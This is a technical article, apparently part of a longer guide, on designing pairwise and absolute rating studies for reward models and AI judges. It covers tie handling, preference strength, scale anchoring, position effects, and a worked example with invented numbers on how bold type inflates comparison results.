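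### Agreement as a measure of strength

*ResponseRank* trained the reward model to give larger score gaps to pairs with stronger preferences. The researchers ran the experiment 30 times on MultiPref, which has four annotations per pair, splitting the data differently each time. When they measured preference strength by how much the annotators agreed, accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 3.0 points higher than with the standard loss. When they used the annotators' own labels of "slight" or "clear" preference, the gain was only 0.6 points, which could have been chance.

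Agreement was the more useful signal, but it doesn't distinguish an important difference from a trivial one that everybody notices. If four annotators all say that egg answer B is slightly better, their agreement makes the preference look as strong as possible, even though each of them called the difference slight. Better benchmark accuracy doesn't rule out this problem, because a reward model can predict the winner without capturing how much the difference matters.

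### Whether to discard close pairs

Developers often remove close pairs before training. For Llama 3, Meta filtered out pairs with similar responses. Wang and colleagues excluded the 22% of pairs whose average preference rounded to zero because they considered these labels too uncertain to be useful. The average rounds to zero, for example, when two annotators slightly prefer one response and a third slightly prefers the other. When three annotators each have only a slight preference, this rule keeps a pair only if they all agree, so it can triple the learned reward for a minor feature, as in the bold-type example.

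Ghafouri and colleagues favor excluding or down-weighting labels that don't reflect a real preference, but they accept that a weak preference can be informative. If someone chooses response A in 75% of contexts, training on that preference can be reasonable. Repeating pairs can help developers tell such a preference from a guess.

Discarding ties can inflate a learned reward, just as it can inflate a leaderboard lead. Suppose raters judge 1,000 pairs that differ only in bold type. They call 700 pairs ties, prefer the bold response in 200, and prefer the plain one in 100. Counting each tie as half a win for each side gives bold type a reward of 0.20. Discarding the ties raises it to 0.69, because they were the main evidence that bold type seldom matters.

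A model that explicitly assigns a probability to ties can learn from them directly. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) applies the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models to preference training. In both, the loss for a tie is lowest when the two scores are equal. With ν = 2 in Davidson's model, this loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.93 when they are 2 points apart and 1.56 when they are 4 points apart. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) also reports benefits from including ties, but its researchers had no preference data in which people had marked ties.

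Removing close pairs may still make sense when their labels are mostly guesses, since random labels add noise and a large reward model can memorize them. But removing them also leaves fewer training examples of differences that should have little effect on the reward model's scores. Many such differences will come up later, when the model ranks several good responses from the same chat model. Developers can measure this effect by training one reward model with the close pairs and another without them, then comparing how far apart each one scores the responses in control pairs.

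## Choosing and testing a rating design

The best design depends on what the labels are for. If a team wants to know which of two chatbots is better, an exaggerated gap is acceptable as long as the order is right. But a team deciding whether to publish a medical answer needs to know whether the answer meets a standard, which it may not do even if it beats another answer.

### Designs for four purposes

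| Purpose | Design | Main reason | Cost | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking two similar systems | Pairwise comparison with a tie option | Raters apply the same standard to both responses | Many judgments if the systems are close | A shared taste for a minor feature decides the ranking |
| Deciding whether a response is good enough to release | Absolute rating against written criteria | The decision depends on a threshold, not on a competitor | Writing the criteria and training raters | Raters give almost everything the same score |
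| Predicting the satisfaction of users who see one answer | Separate groups, each seeing one response | Raters are in the same position as users | More people and more ratings | Raters overlook errors that harm users |
| Training a reward model | Comparison with strength of preference, plus some ratings | Comparisons give the order and ratings give the level | Two kinds of label | A consistent but trivial preference earns a large reward |

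*JudgmentBench* (2026) tested how much comparison can help with ranking. Researchers designed outputs to differ in quality, and annotators either compared them in pairs or scored them against a rubric (a list of criteria). The ranking from comparisons had a correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, while the ranking from rubric scores had a correlation of 0.15. The higher-quality output won 66.9% of direct comparisons and 54.2% of those where the researchers derived the winner from rubric scores.

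However, the researchers estimated that about 66% of the comparison win rate's advantage over chance was associated with length. Without that share, the win rate would be about 56%. Favoring longer responses isn't necessarily a bias, but it could put the wordier of two equally good systems ahead. Ranking close systems also takes many judgments, as Lee's formula shows.

*Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found no significant overall difference between comparison and absolute rating for AI judges. When Qwen 2.5 72B judged replies for coherence, its ratings agreed with the reference labels better than its comparisons did (a kappa of 0.353 against 0.245). But many judges gave every reply the same score, which made their ratings useless for ranking, so developers should check how many different scores a judge uses before relying on its ratings.

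A release decision usually needs an absolute rating, because the better of two responses can still be unacceptable. Tripathi and colleagues recommend absolute scoring for judging whether a response is correct or follows instructions. Raters can apply a specific criterion such as "states the maximum daily dose" more consistently than "is helpful," which leaves more room for taste. Developers can also include some responses with known errors and check that raters fail them.

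Ratings that are adequate for a release decision may be poor at picking the best of several responses to one question. In Landesberg's main test, GPT-5's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 across all responses, but at only 0.27 among responses to the same question. Much of the overall agreement came from recognizing that some questions had better answers than others. When GPT-5 picked the top-rated of four responses, it achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over a random pick. With two responses, switching from ratings to comparisons raised this figure from 21.1% to 61.2%, although 500 of the pairs were easy because one response was deliberately bad.

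To predict users' satisfaction, developers can have each person judge only one response. Reaching the same precision then takes more ratings than if the same people judged every response. Satisfaction may also be the wrong goal, since a reader could be pleased with a fluent translation that gives the wrong dose of a medicine.

A reward model needs to learn which response is better and whether the difference matters. Comparisons with a strength of preference provide some of this information, and ratings of the same responses add how good each one is on a fixed scale. Wang and colleagues got their best benchmark result by training on both. But strength labels don't by themselves prevent inflated rewards, because margin losses like Llama 2's set no upper limit on the reward gap between the most closely matched responses.

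### Imitating the user's situation

The advice to imitate separate evaluation comes from Hsee and Zhang, who illustrated it with a story about a man buying loudspeakers. He was choosing between two equally expensive models, one attractive and the other ugly. He compared them in the store and bought the ugly pair because it sounded slightly better. At home, its appearance annoyed him so much that he moved it to the basement.

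Hsee and Zhang described three ways the salesperson could have helped him predict which pair he would enjoy more:

1. Put both pairs side by side, let him switch between them with a remote control, and ask which he enjoys more.
2. Leave both pairs side by side, but ask him to concentrate on one, write down his overall impression, and then do the same for the other.
3. Put the pairs in different rooms. Ask him to write down his impression of the first, send him away for a cup of tea, and then repeat the procedure with the second.

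They expected the first method to give the worst prediction and the third the best, but they didn't test this. For the egg answers, the first method is an ordinary pairwise comparison. In the second, a rater scores each answer in turn with both on the screen, and the third adds a break between the two ratings. Having different people rate each answer separates the ratings more than the third method does.

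More broadly, they advised people to evaluate options the way they will experience the result, either side by side or alone. Someone buying a dress for a party, for example, should compare dresses side by side if the guests will compare them too. Similarly, side-by-side tests suit a chatbot feature that shows users two drafts and asks them to keep one. Hsee and Zhang also recommended joint evaluation when the goal is something other than enjoyment, such as admitting the students with the most academic potential.

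### Tie options and strength of preference

A tie option makes people less likely to name a winner between two equally good responses, but many still do. *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2003) describes food research in which more than 2,000 consumers compared pairs of supposedly identical products. When consumers compared two samples of the same potato chips and had one "no preference" option, only about 30% chose it. With two or three such options, as many as 60% chose one of them.

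The answer format can change the tie rate a lot even when the product stays the same. *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2008) found that most consumers reported a preference between identical samples of chips, orange juice or cookies. Liking scales produced slightly fewer of these false preferences than a direct choice did. A six-point scale produced the fewest, which the researchers attributed to its small number of categories. Every condition presented the samples in pairs, so the results show the effect of the answer format, not of seeing options together.

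These rates don't carry over directly to AI responses. Two chips from one bag may differ a little in salt or crispness, while readers can easily see that two texts are identical. But the studies do show that people can pick a winner without good reason, even when they could call a tie.

Asking annotators how strongly they prefer a response lets developers separate weak preferences from strong ones. For *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model from the company Cohere, annotators scored each response from 1 to 5 and then chose among five options, ranging from one response being much better to the other being much better, with a tie in the middle. The five options didn't change how the models ranked, but Cohere found that they made annotators more confident in their answers.

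A single weak preference may be too unstable to rely on. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated comparisons after three days and favored the same response in 68% of 75 cases. Preferences marked "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers tested models only on pairs marked "much better." This reduces noise in the test but removes the pairs most likely to show whether a model exaggerates small differences. Developers who need those pairs can keep them and collect several judgments of each.

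Small gaps between ratings can be uninformative. In *ReFigBench* (2026), an automated judge scored attempts to rebuild scientific figures as editable PowerPoint slides. When two scores differed by less than 2 points, people chose the higher-scoring attempt only 46.7% of the time, about what chance would produce. When the scores differed by at least 10 points, people chose it 87.0% of the time. A developer can run the same check and treat gaps too small to predict people's choices as ties.

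### Scoring one response before revealing the other

A rating form can hide response B until the rater has scored A. The rater then scores B, sees both responses and chooses between them. Only the first score is a fully separate evaluation. If half the raters start with A and half with B, the first scores alone amount to an experiment with two separate groups.

The form could also keep each rater's original scores and let them revise those scores after seeing both responses. If raters who had given egg answer A a 6 often lowered it to 5 after seeing B, the revisions would measure the effect of comparison directly. One drawback is that raters may choose the response they scored higher just to be consistent.

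Some researchers use the opposite order. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of computer-generated speech in Indian languages, raters first made an overall choice between two clips, locked it in, and then compared the clips on six specific qualities. The researchers wanted an immediate overall judgment and worried that raters would otherwise rationalize their choices. This order keeps the detailed questions from influencing the choice, but it doesn't reduce the effect of hearing the clips together.

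Scoring each response separately may also reduce accuracy. In *MENLO* (2025), AI judges graded responses in 47 languages on a five-point rubric, seeing either one response or a pair. Judges did better when they saw the pair, even compared with judges that saw one response and three graded examples. This is a reason to keep the final comparison when the goal is to find the better response.

For AI judges, PRePair combines separate analysis with a final comparison. The judge first analyzes each response in a separate call, without seeing the other. It then receives both responses and both analyses, and picks a winner. Jeong and colleagues also tested a version in which the judge wrote the same kind of analyses with both responses in view. The next table shows how often each method agreed with the human choice.

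| Judge | Adversarial pairs, compared directly | Adversarial pairs, analyzed with both in view | Adversarial pairs, PRePair | Ordinary pairs, compared directly | Ordinary pairs, PRePair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 36.1% | 37.6% | 54.2% | 60.7% | 61.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.0% | 68.7% | 78.1% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4 | 77.7% | 78.4% | 80.9% | 67.9% | 65.3% |
| GPT-4o | 85.9% | 86.2% | 86.2% | 69.4% | 69.5% |

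Writing analyses with both responses in view barely helped the two judges that were weakest on adversarial pairs, so most of their gain came from hiding the other response. This is some of the clearest evidence that the way responses are presented affects AI judges. But GPT-4o's gain over direct comparison was one pair out of 319, and two judges became slightly less accurate on ordinary pairs. All these judges are now old. The test also didn't include pairs of equal quality, so PRePair's effect on false winners is unknown.

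PRePair needs three calls instead of one to compare two responses. The proportion of extra calls shrinks in a larger ranking because the judge can reuse its analysis of each response. Comparing every pair among ten responses takes 45 calls, and PRePair adds only ten.

### Fixing the scale

Comparisons with fixed examples can produce absolute scores. Lawrence, Williamson and Shelton (2025), in *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too*, had a language model write the worst and best summaries of an article it could, and then three of intermediate quality. The judge compares a new summary with each of these five references and estimates the probability that it is better, worse or similar. The score is:

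score = sum over i from 1 to 5 of i × (P(better than reference i) - P(worse than reference i))

Suppose the judge is certain that a summary is better than references 1, 2 and 3, similar to reference 4, and worse than reference 5. Its score is 1 + 2 + 3 + 0 - 5 = 1. If it were also clearly better than reference 4, it would score 5. The score doesn't depend on which other summaries are competing, so a developer can set a threshold for it.

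Lawrence and colleagues measured how well the scores matched human ratings of several texts written for the same article or prompt. With Llama-3 8B as the judge, the average correlations were:

| Method | News summaries | Dialogue | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary direct scoring | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Scoring against five references | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| PairS-beam, a comparison method | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.30 |

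Scoring against references worked better than ordinary scoring in all three cases, but Lawrence and colleagues tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The method also requires five new references for each article and quality, and five comparisons for each text. If the references for one article are weaker than those for another, the same score can mean different things. The judge is still comparing, so it could give a bold response a higher score only because the references are plain.

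*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* used people's ratings to fix the scale. The researchers first selected paintings whose ratings the experts largely agreed on, covering different levels of quality, to serve as anchors. They then estimated every painting's quality from the comparisons, using Elo updates. After each pass through the comparisons, they moved each anchor's estimate, q, part of the way toward a target based on its average rating:

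new q = q + α × (target - q)

A larger α gives the ratings more influence. Finally, they converted the estimates to a scale from 1 to 5:

score = 1 + 4/(1 + exp(-(a × q + b)))

Fitting the curve to the anchors gives the values of a and b. If a is 1 and b is 0, estimates of 0, 1 and 2 become scores of 3.0, 3.9 and 4.5. The comparisons largely determine the order of the paintings, and the agreed ratings determine what a score of 4 means.

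As a check, the researchers repeated the procedure with Davidson's model for ties. The two sets of scores differed by an average of 0.157 points with anchors and 0.282 without them. The scores therefore depend little on the choice of statistical model, though they could still be inaccurate. Some of the agreement was inevitable, because both calculations pulled the anchors toward the same ratings.

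This procedure could limit an inflated gap between AI responses. If the egg answers were both anchors with an average rating of 4.5, each pass would pull their estimates back together, even if B kept winning. For responses that aren't anchors, it wouldn't remove the effect of a shared preference for friendly endings. Comparing every pair also takes a lot of work, so when the researchers had an AI model label paintings for training, they first ranked 50 paintings and compared each remaining one with only ten of those. That took about 31,000 comparisons instead of 4.5 million.

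### Listing the required facts first

Raters may give more weight to content if they decide what a good answer must contain before they compare. A 2026 evaluation at TREC, a research program run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, shows how preferences might change, but it wasn't a controlled test. In *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026*, Zendel, Ran and colleagues (2026) describe the systems they entered, which search a large document collection and write reports with citations. Human assessors compared reports from two of these systems, one using the open-weight model GLM-5 and the other using GPT-5.6-Sol.

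In the first batch, assessors compared the reports as a whole and favored the GLM-5 system on 13 of 17 topics (p = 0.006). For the 25 topics in the second batch, assessors first used source documents to list the facts a good report should contain. The GPT-5.6-Sol system had the higher overall rating in this batch, but its lead could have been due to chance (p = 0.110).

Listing the facts may have drawn assessors' attention to content. The GPT-5.6-Sol system's reports contained more of the essential facts in both batches, while the GLM-5 system's were easier to read on all 17 topics in the first batch. But the topics changed along with the instructions, and the GLM-5 system may instead have done worse on the new topics. On one of these, a fault reduced its report to a single sentence, and the report lost all eight comparisons. Zendel and colleagues also found no link between how much easier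 a report was to read and how strongly assessors preferred it.

Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly assigning assessors to list the facts or not, and having both groups compare reports on the same topics. Even a clear effect wouldn't show which group was right, because a checklist can make raters overlook clarity, which also matters to readers.

### Measuring distortion in one's own data

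Developers can measure inflation with one set of responses and four groups of raters. Before they start, they should decide how large an error they can accept. The standards organization ASTM advises everyone affected by a preference test to agree in advance on the acceptable risk of finding a preference that doesn't exist and of missing one that does.

The set should include control pairs, in which the two responses are equally good, mixed in with ordinary pairs so that raters don't recognize the test. Exact copies are too easy to spot. Some control pairs can be two rewordings with the same facts and similar length, to measure how often raters name a winner for no good reason. Others can be the same text with and without one feature, such as bold type, to test whether raters consistently favor that feature. If possible, developers should confirm that the responses are equal from the way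 they were made or with an automatic check, because asking people to compare them could introduce the bias under study.

The set should also include some pairs in which one response has a serious error that raters can notice without seeing the other response. If showing the responses side by side widens the rating gap by the same proportion for these pairs as for the control pairs, raters may simply be spreading out their scores.

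Each group then judges the same responses in one of four ways:

| | Score from 1 to 7 | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Together | Group 1 scores both responses | Group 2 picks A, B or tie |
| Alone | Group 3 scores one response from each pair | Group 4 gives one response from each pair a thumbs up or down |

Developers should assign raters to groups at random and run all four groups in the same period, so that differences in experience don't affect the results. In the two groups that see one response, half the raters see only A and the other half see only B.

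The order of the responses also affects the result, especially with AI judges. Zendel and colleagues had a model compare two of their systems, and one system won 37.7% of decisive comparisons when its report came first and 76.7% when it came second. An AI judge can evaluate every pair in both orders. For human raters, it is enough to randomize the order and swap the responses when a rater sees a pair again.

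Judges should repeat about a tenth of the comparisons a few days later to show which winners are stable. Yagubyan found that on many tasks with almost no difference in average score, the winner often changed when the judge repeated the comparison.

The analysis has four parts:

- The main measure is the average gap between A and B when raters score them together, minus the gap when they score them alone.
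- For control pairs, developers should calculate the share of decisive labels and how those labels split between the two sides.
- Comparing the scores and choices of the two groups that saw both responses shows whether the answer format had an effect of its own.
- The difference in thumbs-up rates shows whether a feature changes how many people are satisfied with a response they see alone.

Some food researchers use identical pairs to screen out people who avoid the "no preference" option, as Sung, Lee and colleagues (2011) describe in *Paired Preference Tests*. *Paired Preference Tests with Reversed Hidden Demand Characteristics* reports that this often leaves only 20% to 35% of the sample, although unusual instructions and questions raised that to 80% to 90%. Researchers can avoid this loss by keeping everyone and using responses to the identical pairs as a baseline, but that baseline is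 an estimate. Christensen, Ennis and colleagues (2014) showed in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option* that one proposed test finds too many false differences unless the baseline comes from a very large sample.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a company's new chatbot puts key phrases in bold, unlike the old one. The company makes 400 control pairs, each with a plain answer and the same answer with bold phrases. For simplicity, each judgment comes from a different person. All the results in this example are invented.

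| Group | Plain answer | Bold answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, average score | 5.80 | 5.84 | 0.04 |
| Together, average score | 5.60 | 5.90 | 0.30 |
| Alone, thumbs up | 84% | 85% | 1 point |
| Together, choice (60% ties) | 10% | 30% | 20 points |

Comparison has increased the average gap by 0.30 - 0.04, or 0.26 points. To find the uncertainty, suppose the difference between the two scores for a pair has a standard deviation of 1.4 when different people score the answers alone and 1.0 when one person scores both. The standard error of the increase is:

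√(1.4²/400 + 1.0²/400) ≈ 0.086

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.43, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Suppose that in pairs with a serious error, the gap was 1.50 points when the responses were rated alone and 1.65 when they were rated together. Raters spread those scores only about 10% further apart, which can't explain why the gap for bold type grew from 0.04 to 0.30. The results suggest that comparison led raters to give more weight to bold type.

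The choice format seems to have added little. If differences in the joint scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 1.0, a tie threshold of 0.88 points reproduces the 60% tie rate. With that threshold, the bold answer would win 28% of the time and the plain one 12%, close to the actual 30% and 10%.

Having raters judge 100 of the pairs again shows whether they were guessing when they picked winners. Suppose they named a winner for 40 of these pairs the first time, and picked the same winner again for 26. If they had answered at random in the same overall proportions, only about 10 would have matched. So many raters had a stable preference for bold or plain text, even though it made almost no difference to the scores given by people who saw only one answer.

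The company then compares the two chatbots' actual answers to 400 questions. Raters prefer the new chatbot 150 times and the old one 90 times, and call 160 ties. On a standard test of the 240 decisive labels, the new chatbot would be a clear winner, because equally good chatbots would produce a split this uneven only about once in 10,000 tests. But its lead is 15% of all pairs, while bold type alone produced a lead of 20% on the control pairs. Subtracting the second lead from the first gives -5 points, with a 95% interval from about -14 to 4, so there is no good evidence that the new chatbot's content is better.

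Subtracting one lead from the other could overcorrect, because bold type may matter less when answers differ in substance, as citations did for GPT-5.5. The company can check by removing the bold type from the new chatbot's answers and having new raters compare them with the old chatbot's. If the new chatbot still leads, the remaining lead must come from something other than bold type.

The thumbs-up rates are the most direct evidence on whether to keep the bold type. The 1-point difference between them has a margin of error of about 5 points either way, so bold type could still matter to a few users in every hundred. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 2,500 ratings of each version.
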